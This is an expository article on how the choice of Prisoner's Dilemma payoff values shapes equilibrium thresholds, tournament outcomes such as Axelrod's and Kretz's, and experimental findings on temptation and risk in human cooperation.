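Huynh and colleagues' baseline is Axelrod's matrix doubled. Their negative version is 3-2-1-0 with 3 subtracted from each payoff, so it is also Tucker's game. Subtracting 2 from each payoff in 4-3-1-0 gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, the mildest of the three Rapoport and Chammah games described above. Baumann and colleagues' learning agents therefore played the same game as Rapoport and Chammah's students in the 1960s.

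Some matrices look similar but are different games. Going from 5-3-1-0 to 4-3-1-0 changes one payoff by one point but halves g. Going from 40-30-5-0 to 40-35-5-0 cuts g by more than half, because a higher R reduces the temptation gain and increases the cooperation gain. Matrices that look very different can also have nearly the same g and l. Jung and Hoey compared their agents with people who had played for 10, 7, 0 and 0, which gives a g of 0.43. The matrix 1.4-1-0-0 gives a g of 0.40, and l is zero in both.

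### Families with one adjustable number

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b, and a defector does nothing. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, so g and l are equal. Biologists find this version convenient because b and c have an obvious meaning. For instance, c can be the food one animal gives up, and b what another animal gains from it.

Every matrix in which g equals l is a donation game in some unit. The benefit b is twice the cost c in 3-2-1-0, three times in 4-3-1-0, seven times in 40-35-5-0, and ten times in 11-10-1-0. No values of b and c produce 5-3-1-0, because a player who cooperates gives up 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A result that holds for every donation game may therefore fail for 5-3-1-0, the most famous Prisoner's Dilemma matrix.

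Pinheiro and Santos (2018), in *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, introduce cooperation in terms of costs and benefits, but their model uses R = 1, P = 0 and S = 1 − T, with 1 < T ≤ 2. They do this to simplify the parameter space, leaving T as the only parameter. This is the donation game again, because dividing the donation payoffs by b − c gives R = 1, P = 0, T = b/(b − c) and S = 1 − T. The permitted values of T cover every donation game in which the benefit is at least twice the cost.

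Pinheiro and Santos call T the temptation parameter, but raising it also lowers S. Raising T from 1.2 to 1.5 lowers S from −0.2 to −0.5, which is equivalent to cutting the benefit from six times the cost to three times. As in Weng and Lee's experiments, a fall in cooperation could come from either the higher T or the lower S.

The weak Prisoner's Dilemma isolates the temptation payoff. With R = 1 and P = S = 0, raising T changes g and leaves l at zero. Modellers often write T = b here, which can be confused with the b in the donation game, where it is the benefit to the partner. Because a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector, the weak game can't be used to study how temptation affects players who also fear exploitation. At T = 1.4, l is 0 in the weak game and 0.4 in Pinheiro and Santos's family, although R and P are the same in both and a graph of cooperation against T would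 have the same horizontal axis.

### Why researchers have not agreed

The original theory gave no reason to prefer one set of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first defines the game with ordinal payoffs, which show that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. The one-shot argument depends only on this ranking, so Tucker's units of fine and reward were sufficient.

The values start to matter when researchers ask other questions, and different questions favour different matrices, so people have little reason to adopt one another's. A modeller plotting cooperation against a single variable will prefer a one-parameter family. An experimenter needs amounts that participants care about and the budget can cover. A teacher or tournament organiser wants small round numbers, and a researcher training neural networks may recentre the payoffs to keep learning stable. Baumann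 and colleagues needed to compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with Chicken and the stag hunt, so they fixed R and P and varied the other two payoffs.

Switching to a common matrix would also require changes elsewhere in many models. Baumann and colleagues cap the extra reward that an outside agent can give at 3 points. Pinheiro and Santos tax what a player earns above a threshold, which they set equal to R in most of their simulations. These amounts are in the same units as the payoffs, so multiplying T, R, P and S by ten would not change g and l, but a 3-point bonus would then have almost no effect unless it was increased too.

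Real dilemmas rarely come with known payoffs that might settle which values to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two people each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. If your own cap is worth 1 to you and the other cap is worth k, then T = k + 1, R = k, P = 1 and S = 0. The payoffs are 3-2-1-0 when k = 2, 4-3-1-0 when k = 3, and 11-10-1-0 when k = 10, and no value of k gives Axelrod's payoffs. The story fixes the structure of the game but not k, which determines how tempting it is to keep both caps.

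Even where money or prison terms are known, they may not measure what the players want. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that compassion for an accomplice makes true Prisoner's Dilemmas rare in practice. That may be too strong, since many people deal with strangers and rivals for whom they feel little compassion. Still, the possibility of compassion makes it harder to defend any particular set of numbers as realistic.

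No theory or measurement settles which payoffs to use, so the strongest argument for 5-3-1-0 is that so many researchers have used it. A new strategy tested on those payoffs can be compared directly with decades of older ones. That is a good reason to choose the matrix, and it gets stronger with each researcher who does. But the matrix's popularity is not evidence that g = 1 and l = 0.5 are typical of the situations people care about.

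### Does the efficiency condition belong to the definition?

Researchers also disagree about which matrices qualify as Prisoner's Dilemmas. The Axelrod library's documentation, Jung and Hoey, Pinheiro and Santos, and Park and colleagues all define the game by the payoff ordering alone. Baumann and colleagues add the efficiency condition, as Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod did earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the condition is "sometimes included".

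The argument for including the condition 2R > T + S is that the word "cooperation" becomes misleading without it, as in Park and colleagues' game with R = 15. Their simulated agents respond both to payoffs and to what the other agent seems inclined to do, and an attention parameter sets the weight of this social influence. Mutual cooperation becomes stable only when the parameter exceeds roughly half the larger of T − R and P − S. This threshold is 12.5 when R is 15 and 5 when R is 30. But at R = 15, two agents who took turns exploiting each other would average 20 each. Stable cooperation therefore requires a higher attention parameter at R = 15 than at R = 30, yet gives each agent less than taking turns would.

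The usual argument for defection, though, does not depend on the condition. Two people who play the 40-15-5-0 game once, and can't coordinate who defects, still face the same dilemma. Some of the laboratory games in Mengel's comparison also fail the condition, and it would be odd to say that their participants weren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The choice of definition affects how far a researcher can raise the temptation payoff. In Axelrod's matrix, a researcher who includes the condition has to stop before T reaches 6, because beyond that point the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, while one who leaves it out can go on to T = 50 and describe the whole range as one game with increasing temptation. Definitions that include the condition also differ at the boundary. The encyclopedia's version allows 2R to equal T + S, as it does in the split-or-steal game in *Golden Balls*, but Baumann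 and colleagues require 2R to be greater.

A few authors also set a lower limit on T + S. The encyclopedia discusses such a condition, that P should be no more than the average of T and S, but its author knows of no definition that includes it. The experimental paper *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* does include a strict version. It requires 2R > T + S > 2P, so that taking turns is worse than mutual cooperation but better than mutual defection. In the normalised form, this means g and l must differ by less than 1. Applied to each player separately, the rule would exclude the game that Flood and Dresher ran in 1950, because T + S was exactly 2P for both Alchian and Williams.

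It seems better to keep the ordering as the definition and treat the efficiency condition as an extra restriction that authors can state when they need it, which avoids disqualifying experiments from the past seventy years. The encyclopedia calls a game that meets this restriction a "pure" Prisoner's Dilemma, meaning that no pair of independent strategies would make both players better off than full cooperation.

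### Would a common standard help?

Conflicting results troubled researchers almost from the start. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, compared experiments that found little cooperation with others that found much more, and traced the contradiction to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. A shared matrix would remove one such difference. If two laboratories used the same payoffs and still got different results, they could rule out the matrix as the cause and look at the instructions, the participants or the length of the game.

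A standard would have to cover more than the matrix. Tirapongprasert and colleagues use 5-3-1-0, and Huynh and colleagues' baseline doubles those payoffs, so the two games have the same g and l. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell the model that each round has a 70 per cent chance of leading to another, whereas Huynh and colleagues run exactly ten rounds. Theory treats an uncertain ending very differently from a known one, so the two studies are not directly comparable. In experiments with people, a standard would also need to set the money per point, because a payoff of 5 can mean five cents or five dollars.

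A single standard could also hide how much a finding depends on the payoffs. In experiments with people on networks, defectors tend to earn more than cooperators, and Jung and Hoey tested whether simulated agents would reproduce this pattern. Agents that imitated their neighbours reproduced it in every setting with 3-2-1-0, in 6.7 per cent of settings with 1.4-1-0-0, and in none with 11-10-1-0. If 3-2-1-0 had been the standard, imitation would have looked like a good model of human play on this test. Jung and Hoey count imitation as a failure because, in their view, a successful model should work with any reward matrix.

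That result supports using 5-3-1-0 as a common reference point, but alongside other matrices. If researchers always set T to 5, they could compare strategies very precisely but would learn nothing about what happens when T is 4 or 5.5.

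## How the temptation payoff changes repeated play

With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperator scores 2 points more in that round than by cooperating. If the two will meet again, the partner can retaliate, and the defector can lose more in later rounds than it gained. Raising T increases the immediate gain, so later rounds have to count for more if cooperation is to remain the better choice. How much more depends on the partner's strategy, and a rise in T that barely affects one cooperative strategy can make another unworkable.

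The usual way to measure this is to find the smallest discount factor δ at which two players using a strategy are in a Nash equilibrium. At that δ or above, neither can earn more by doing something else while the other keeps to the strategy.

### Grim trigger

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T now and at most P in each later round, because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as good when

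R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With Axelrod's payoffs this is 2/4, or 0.5. The normalised version is g/(1 + g), so the threshold does not depend on the units.

Grim trigger is the harshest response available, since a player can always get at least P by defecting. If δ is too low for grim trigger, it is too low for any strategy that relies on steady mutual cooperation. But grim trigger can sustain cooperation even when T is very large, as long as δ is high enough. Raising T from 5 to 6 raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.6, and even at T = 500 the minimum is only 0.996.

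### Tit-for-tat

Defecting forever against tit-for-tat earns the same as defecting forever against grim trigger, so tit-for-tat needs at least the same δ. But a defector can also make peace. They defect once and earn T, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, earning S, and then return to mutual cooperation. Compared with cooperating throughout, they gain T − R in the first round and lose R − S in the second. The loss outweighs the gain when

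**δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)**

Tit-for-tat has to deter both permanent defection and a single defection followed by a return to cooperation, so the discount factor δ must be at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With Axelrod's payoffs, these are 0.5 and 0.67. If δ is 0.6, neither of two grim-trigger players gains by defecting, but a player facing tit-for-tat does better by defecting once and then cooperating again.

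Making peace is the more attractive deviation whenever g is larger than l. In donation games, where g equals l, tit-for-tat and grim trigger have the same threshold. Lowering the sucker's payoff S from 0 to −1 in Axelrod's matrix reduces the tit-for-tat threshold from 0.67 to 0.5, because the defector then receives less when making peace.

The second fraction reaches 1 when T + S equals 2R, and the efficiency condition fails at that point. Researchers usually justify the condition as stopping players from profiting by taking turns defecting, but it also determines whether tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium at any δ below 1.

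A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody wants to defect first. Game theorists often also require that players would want to carry out their punishments, a property called subgame perfection. Grim trigger meets this requirement because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect. Tit-for-tat generally does not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other. If δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), which is high enough to deter a single defection, the victim would do better to forgive than to punish.

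### Win-stay, lose-shift

If one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects, that player earns T, both then defect and earn P, and both return to cooperation. The defector gains T − R and loses R − P one round later, so the strategy is an equilibrium when

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)**

This threshold is g. A partner who defected in every round would earn T, P, T, P and so on, which leads to the same condition. Both players also want to carry out the punishment, because a player who cooperated during the round of mutual defection would earn S and prolong the punishment.

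Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round, so it can't deter defection when the temptation gain (T − R) is larger than the cooperation gain (R − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, both gains are 2 points, and no δ below 1 makes the strategy an equilibrium. At T = 4.9, it is an equilibrium for a δ of 0.95 or more. The most widely used matrix in the literature is therefore exactly at the boundary where win-stay, lose-shift stops being an equilibrium, which makes it harder to interpret simulations in which learning programs settle on that strategy.

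Very long games don't fully solve this problem. Akin studies players who care only about their long-run average payoff, and separates two properties that a cooperative strategy might have. The first is that no partner can average more than R against it. The second, which Akin calls "good", is that if a partner averages at least R, the strategy's user also averages R. At T = 5, a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift averages (5 + 1)/2, or 3 points, the same as from cooperating, while the other player alternates between 0 and 1 and averages half a point. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore has the first property but not the second.

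A longer punishment would deter a larger gain. If both players responded to any defection with two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again, the condition would be δ + δ² ≥ g. For Axelrod's payoffs, this requires δ to be at least about 0.62.

### Cooperating with an uncertain partner

The thresholds so far assume that the partner is already using the cooperative strategy. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ and T are, so players may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. The grim-trigger threshold also doesn't depend on S. It is 0.5 in Axelrod's matrix and would still be 0.5 if a player lost a thousand points by cooperating with a defector. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, object that standard models of repeated cooperation leave out what players get when somebody cheats them. They find that for many combinations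 of payoffs and δ, cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one.

To measure the risk, suppose the partner will play either grim trigger or always defect, and the player has to choose between the same two strategies.

- If the partner plays grim trigger, choosing it too forgoes T − R now and gains R − P in every later round, for a net gain of δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − R).
- If the partner always defects, choosing grim trigger loses P − S in the first round and nothing after that.

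Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice when the two kinds of partner are equally likely. The net gain must then be at least P − S, which simplifies to

**δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S)**

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is 0.6. The threshold equals 1 − K, where K is Rapoport's index, because the threshold and K both assume even odds about the partner. Psychologists who chose games by K in the 1960s were therefore also choosing them, without knowing it, by how risky cooperation would be in repeated play.

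Risk dominance also takes into account S, the payoff from being exploited. Lowering S to −1 in Axelrod's matrix raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.67, although it also makes tit-for-tat easier to sustain once both players are using it. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derive such a threshold from a set of axioms, and it is always stricter than the grim-trigger threshold. According to Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, meeting it also guarantees an equilibrium called Semi-Grim, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise otherwise. Semi-Grim remains an equilibrium under small changes in the players' utilities and some uncertainty about what the partner did.

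The even odds are arbitrary, however, and a pass-or-fail test treats a game just above the threshold like one far above it. The size of the basin of attraction of always defect avoids both problems. It is the probability of meeting a grim-trigger partner at which the two strategies do equally well:

**(P − S) / [(P − S) + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − R)]**

If grim trigger is not an equilibrium, the basin is set at 1. For Axelrod's payoffs at δ = 0.75, the basin is 1/(1 + 6 − 2), or 0.2, so a player should cooperate if they think the partner is more than 20 per cent likely to cooperate. A basin below one half means cooperation is risk dominant.

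The basin can rank games differently from the grim-trigger threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran an experiment with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and δ. δ exceeds the grim-trigger threshold by 0.42 in the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5, and by 0.35 in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75. By that measure the first game is more favorable to cooperation, but it also has the larger basin (0.38, compared with 0.27), which favors defection. The first game has a shorter expected future, so a player has less time to make up the loss from being exploited once.

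This analysis considers only two of the infinitely many possible strategies. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat doesn't change the result, because both respond to a constant defector in the same way. Win-stay, lose-shift does much worse in the same comparison because it cooperates with a constant defector every second round. It needs a δ of at least g + l, which is impossible with Axelrod's payoffs because g + l is 1.5 and δ can't exceed 1.

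### Raising T from 4 to 6

The table gives the thresholds for R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 as T rises. A threshold of 1 or more means no δ below 1 is high enough. The last column gives each player's average payoff if the two take turns exploiting each other.

| T | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Risk dominance | Win-stay, lose-shift | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
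| 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 3 |

Every threshold rises with T, but at very different rates. Raising T from 4 to 5 adds 0.10 to the risk-dominance threshold and 0.50 to the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift. At T = 4, two players with a δ of 0.6 could sustain cooperation with any of the three strategies. At T = 4.5 win-stay, lose-shift no longer works, and at T = 5 tit-for-tat doesn't either. Cooperation is still risk dominant at T = 5, but only just, and at T = 6 the players' δ equals the threshold for grim trigger.

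At T = 5, the tit-for-tat threshold is higher than the risk-dominance threshold, which considers only tit-for-tat and always defect. At δ = 0.63, tit-for-tat has a higher expected payoff than always defect against a field split evenly between the two. It is not an equilibrium, however, because a player facing tit-for-tat does better by defecting and then returning to cooperation, an option the risk comparison leaves out.

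At T = 6, players who take turns exploiting each other average 3 points each per round, the same as under mutual cooperation. The player who exploits first does slightly better if δ is below 1, because their 6 points come sooner. When T is above 6, grim trigger can still sustain mutual cooperation, but both players would prefer to take turns if they valued the future enough.

T also has less effect on the risk of cooperating when the future is longer. At δ = 0.6, the basin of always defect grows from 0.33 at T = 4 to 0.50 at T = 5 and 1 at T = 6. At δ = 0.9, it grows only from 0.056 to 0.063 over the same range. An experimenter who raised T in a game with a long future would barely change the risk of cooperating, and might wrongly conclude that temptation doesn't matter. Experiments are needed to show whether people respond to these thresholds at all.

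Lowering R has a larger effect than raising T by the same amount, because it also reduces the benefit of future cooperation. Adding half a point to T in Axelrod's matrix raises the grim-trigger threshold from 0.50 to 0.56. Subtracting half a point from R instead raises it to 0.63 and raises tit-for-tat's threshold to 1.

### How much a player can afford to forgive

The thresholds assume that nobody makes mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their average payoff in a long game is (R + P + S + T)/4 per round, however rare the errors are. With Axelrod's payoffs, that is 2.25 points instead of 3.

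Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. More forgiveness repairs mistakes faster but makes deliberate defection cheaper. Per Molander calculated in 1985 how far a player can go before defectors benefit. The highest safe probability of forgiving a defection is the smaller of

**1 − (T − R)/(R − S)** and **(R − P)/(T − P)**

The first limit deters a partner from defecting once and then making peace, and the second deters a partner from defecting all the time. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player can forgive one defection in three. (The encyclopedia gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, but its own formula gives a third.)

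The second limit equals 1 − (T − R)/(T − P), so the highest safe probability of forgiveness is 1 minus the tit-for-tat threshold, which is the larger of tit-for-tat's two fractions. The two are related because forgiving a defection has the same effect on a would-be defector as the game ending before the partner can retaliate. If δ is below 1, both reduce the expected punishment, and the highest safe probability becomes 1 − (threshold/δ). For Axelrod's payoffs, it falls from 0.33 to 0.26 at δ = 0.9.

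Raising T quickly reduces how often a player can safely forgive a defection. With the other payoffs fixed, the limit is two defections in three at T = 4, one in two at T = 4.5, one in three at T = 5 and one in six at T = 5.5. At T = 6 the limit is zero, and generous tit-for-tat becomes ordinary tit-for-tat. Mistakes also lower scores less as T rises, since two error-prone tit-for-tat players average 2 points at T = 4 and 2.5 at T = 6. Forgiveness is therefore less needed at higher T, but it becomes unsafe before mistakes stop lowering scores.

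### Why tournament rankings depend on the payoffs

An equilibrium threshold tells us whether a strategy holds up against copies of itself. In a tournament, a strategy also has to earn points from everyone else. Its total score is

T × (rounds that paid T) + R × (rounds that paid R) + P × (rounds that paid P) + S × (rounds that paid S)

If the programs ignore the payoffs when choosing their moves, changing T changes their scores but not their moves. Each extra point of T adds one point to a program's score for every time it defected against a cooperator. Tit-for-tat gains relatively little because it defects only after its partner has defected, so it never receives T more often than S.

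Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores, in which tit-for-tat averaged about 504 points a match and the runner-up about 500. Raising T from 5 to 5.5 would have closed that gap if the runner-up exploited a cooperator about eight more times per match than tit-for-tat did.

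The effect of T would also have depended on a few opponents. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning not the first to defect, and they scored close to 600 against one another. Their order depended largely on two lower-ranked programs that Axelrod called kingmakers. Against Downing, one of the two, tit-for-tat earned 597 points and six of the other nice programs earned between 158 and 309. A different T would have changed the value of exploitation in matches like these but hardly affected the matches among the leaders.

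Some programs may play differently when the payoffs change. The entries in Axelrod's second tournament received both players' running scores before each move, so their choices could depend on those scores. People would probably also have submitted different programs if they had known that T would be 4 or 7.

Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat's victory depended on the tournament's format, its criterion for success and its payoffs, though their evidence is much stronger for the first two. To test the format, they split the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of the time, while the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When they counted matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last with no wins, because it can never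 outscore its partner.

Their argument about payoffs is a conjecture, since they did not run the tournament it describes. They start from the harshest of Rapoport and Chammah's games, with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, and suggest changing 50 and −50 to 200 and −200. Being exploited once would then cancel out 200 rounds of mutual cooperation, and they doubt that tit-for-tat would still win. That seems plausible, but the change lowers S as much as it raises T, and the loss that cancels tit-for-tat's earnings comes from S.

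### Re-runs with other programs and other payoffs

Most later tournaments changed the programs or the rules but kept the 5-3-1-0 payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues know of only one tournament that used different payoffs among those that followed Axelrod's format and criterion of success.

For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the original Fortran programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times with Axelrod's payoffs. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. Tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time when Knight and colleagues added one to four new strategies, but it lost its lead when they flipped 1 per cent of moves at random. In a field of 272, the best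 of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never won.

In the second tournament, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.9965. With Axelrod's payoffs, that is far above the thresholds for grim trigger, tit-for-tat and risk dominance. A modest rise in T would not have raised the grim trigger or risk dominance threshold close to this δ, so any change in the ranking would have come mainly from the extra points for each exploitation.

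*A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kretz, 2011) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of payoffs. Kretz entered every deterministic strategy with a given length of memory, which avoided bias from the choice of entrants, and scored the same matches under 17 payoff matrices. After the full round-robin, Kretz repeatedly eliminated every strategy that scored below average and recalculated the scores among those left, until the survivors tied or only one remained.

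Four of the matrices have R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and differ only in T, which is 4, 5, 6 or 7. The table gives the results for the 32 strategies that remember both players' last moves, in tournaments where each strategy also played a copy of itself.

| T | Highest score in the full field | Survivors of the elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grim trigger | Grim trigger, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and one other |
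| 5 | Always defect | Grim trigger, tit-for-tat |
| 6 | Always defect | Grim trigger, tit-for-tat |
| 7 | Always defect | Grim trigger |

Strategy survival closely follows the equilibrium thresholds. Win-stay, lose-shift disappears at T = 5, where its threshold reaches 1, and tit-for-tat disappears at T = 7, after the efficiency condition has failed. Win-stay, lose-shift survived in only two of the 17 matrices. In both, g is below 1 and g + l is exactly 1, the highest value at which the strategy can match always defect in a population split evenly between the two. It did not survive in two other matrices that have g below 1 but a larger l. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that win-stay, lose-shift needs a small exploitation loss as well as a small temptation gain.

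A smaller tournament was even more sensitive to T. Among the eight strategies that remember only the partner's last move, tit-for-tat won the elimination at T = 4 and always defect won it at T = 5. Tit-for-tat won in every matrix where g was no larger than l, and in none of the others. But this pattern depended on including matches between copies of the same strategy. Without those matches, always defect also won at T = 4.

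Some of Axelrod's advice holds up better than the rest when the payoffs change. In the 32-strategy tournaments with self-play, every strategy that survived under all 17 matrices opened with cooperation, kept cooperating with a partner who did the same, and responded to exploitation by defecting. That supports Axelrod's advice to be nice and to retaliate. His advice to forgive gets less support, since grim trigger, which never forgives, survived under 16 of the 17 matrices, compared with 14 for tit-for-tat. The strategies made no mistakes in these matches, though, so forgiveness had less chance to help.

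Even niceness can depend on T when strategies have longer memories. Among the 128 strategies that remember the partner's last two moves, all the survivors at T = 4 opened with cooperation. At T = 5 the only survivor opened with defection, and after the second round it cooperated only if the partner had cooperated two rounds earlier and defected one round earlier. Kretz therefore recommends that anyone modelling a real situation with unknown payoffs repeat the analysis with a different matrix. Nobody in these studies reran Axelrod's tournament with its original entries and a different matrix, so we don't know how far T could move from 5 before tit-for-tat lost.

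## What people do when the payoffs change

The students in Rapoport and Chammah's experiments cooperated more when R was higher, and less when T or P was higher. These results don't show how people react to temptation by itself. The students played many rounds with the same partner, so defecting for a higher payoff in one round could put future cooperation at risk. In some of the games, a higher T also came with a lower S, which gave the students more to lose if their partner defected.

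According to Feehan and Fatima's *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 1972 review of the early experiments by Wrightsman and colleagues suggested that cooperation rises with K, but defection depends mainly on T. This can't be literally true of individual choices, because a player who doesn't cooperate defects, so anything that makes cooperation more common makes defection rarer. It is more plausible as a claim about motives, that people who defect do so mostly to get T. Testing this requires changing T while leaving the other payoffs alone, which few experimenters have done.

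### Why most experiments can't isolate temptation

In 2016 Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini gave four groups of people one-shot games that differed only in R. Cooperation rose with R. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, their paper on the experiment, attributes the increase to the surplus, which is what two players gain by cooperating. But each extra point of R also reduces the temptation gain by a point. Gächter and colleagues point out that the participants may have been responding to the larger surplus, the smaller temptation gain or both.

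Varying P causes a similar problem. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) had each participant play 11 one-shot games with different values of P, and cooperation fell as P rose. A higher P increases the exploitation loss and reduces the cooperation gain, so either change could explain the fall.

T and S are the only payoffs an experimenter can change without changing R − P. In *Cooperation in PD Games*, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) fixed R and P and created four games by combining a high or low T with a high or low S. They found that both greed and fear helped predict cooperation, and greed had the larger effect. However, participants learned the result of each game before playing the next with someone else, and those results influenced later choices. People who had done well in earlier coordination games, where both players gain by settling on the same outcome, were also more likely to cooperate.

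Other experimenters ranked the two motives differently. In *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, Mantilla (2012) used three games and found that fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed, even when people kept the same partner. Schmidt and colleagues (2001) varied R and P and found effects of similar size.

Some of this disagreement might come from differences in what participants expected their partners to do. In 24 games with K close to 0.3 or 0.4, Ng and Au (2016) found that people who expected cooperation cooperated more when the temptation gain was relatively small, while people who expected defection cooperated more when the exploitation loss was relatively small. An experimenter with trusting participants could therefore conclude that greed matters more than fear, and one with suspicious participants could conclude the opposite. However, Ng and Au asked participants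 what they expected, and some may have based their answers on what they already planned to do.

### Comparing experiments that used different payoffs

Mengel's meta-analysis of 96 studies covers a much wider range of payoffs than any single experiment. Mengel found that risk best explains differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explains differences between games repeated a fixed number of times. An earlier version of the paper also reported that temptation reduces cooperation less in longer games, as one would expect if people cooperate early to build a reputation.

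The difference may arise because repeated play changes what people expect. Two players who have cooperated for several rounds can be fairly confident that the other will cooperate again, so either would get roughly the temptation gain by defecting now. Strangers in a one-shot game have no such history and may worry more about being exploited.

In a post for the LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that reducing the risk of cooperating is likely to work better than reducing temptation. But the one-shot result depends heavily on which games count as Prisoner's Dilemmas. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed the 73 games that people played either once or with changing partners. The table gives the estimated change in the cooperation rate for a one-unit rise in each index, holding the other two constant. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

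| Games included | Number | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −0.26* | 0.00 | 0.29* |
| Payoff ordering holds | 66 | −0.14 | 0.05 | 0.36* |
| Ordering and efficiency condition both hold | 36 | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Ordering holds, efficiency condition fails | 30 | −0.18 | −0.17 | 0.44* |

In the full set, raising RISK by 0.1 goes with about 2.5 percentage points less cooperation, and TEMPT has no effect. Removing seven games, including two in which S is higher than P, nearly halves the estimate for RISK. In the 36 games that meet both conditions, neither RISK nor TEMPT is significant.

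RISK loses its effect only partly because the sample is smaller. Its estimate is about four times as large in the 30 games that fail the efficiency condition as in the 36 that meet it, although neither estimate is significant. Gächter and colleagues suggest that when T + S exceeds 2R, some people may cooperate because they don't much mind being exploited. The pair earns more in total when one player exploits the other than when both cooperate, and a low RISK means the exploited player still gets a reasonable amount.

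The re-analysis is better read as inconclusive about TEMPT than as evidence of no effect. The estimate of −0.49 is the largest in the table, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be twice as large or slightly positive. The efficiency condition also makes temptation harder to study. If no payoff is negative, 2R > T + S requires T < 2R, so TEMPT must be below 0.5. Excluding games that fail the condition therefore removes the most tempting ones and leaves less variation for estimating an effect.

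The games also come from experiments with different instructions and procedures, and the researchers chose payoffs for their own reasons. A single experiment with a planned set of matrices avoids these problems.

### Eight games and four changes in temptation

Gächter and colleagues began with a trial in which 62 people played 15 one-shot games. Cooperation rates ranged from 37 to 77 per cent and rose with EFF, but neither TEMPT nor RISK had a significant effect. Few of those games differed in only one index, so for the main experiments they designed eight games in which each index takes a high or low value independently of the others.

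R is 500 in all eight games, and T is either 600 or 800. The games form four pairs that differ only in T, so the temptation gain (T − R) rises from 100 to 300 within each pair. All eight meet the efficiency condition that 2R is greater than T + S, though one meets it narrowly, with 2R at 1,000 and T + S at 980.

In the first main experiment, students at the University of Nottingham and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played all eight games online. Before each choice, they had to correctly answer eight questions about the payoffs. They also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. They didn't see any results until the end, when the software picked one game at random for payment. The analysis covers 154 students and 119 workers.

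In the second experiment, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played just one of the games, about 200 people per game. The table shows the percentage who cooperated at T = 600 and at T = 800.

| P | S | Students, all eight games | Workers, all eight games | Workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | 49 → 36 | 59 → 47 | 61 → 59 |
| 200 | 20 | 45 → 38 | 60 → 40 | 64 → 53 |
| 400 | 180 | 38 → 28 | 50 → 45 | 47 → 56 |
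| 400 | 40 | 33 → 28 | 48 → 42 | 50 → 53 |

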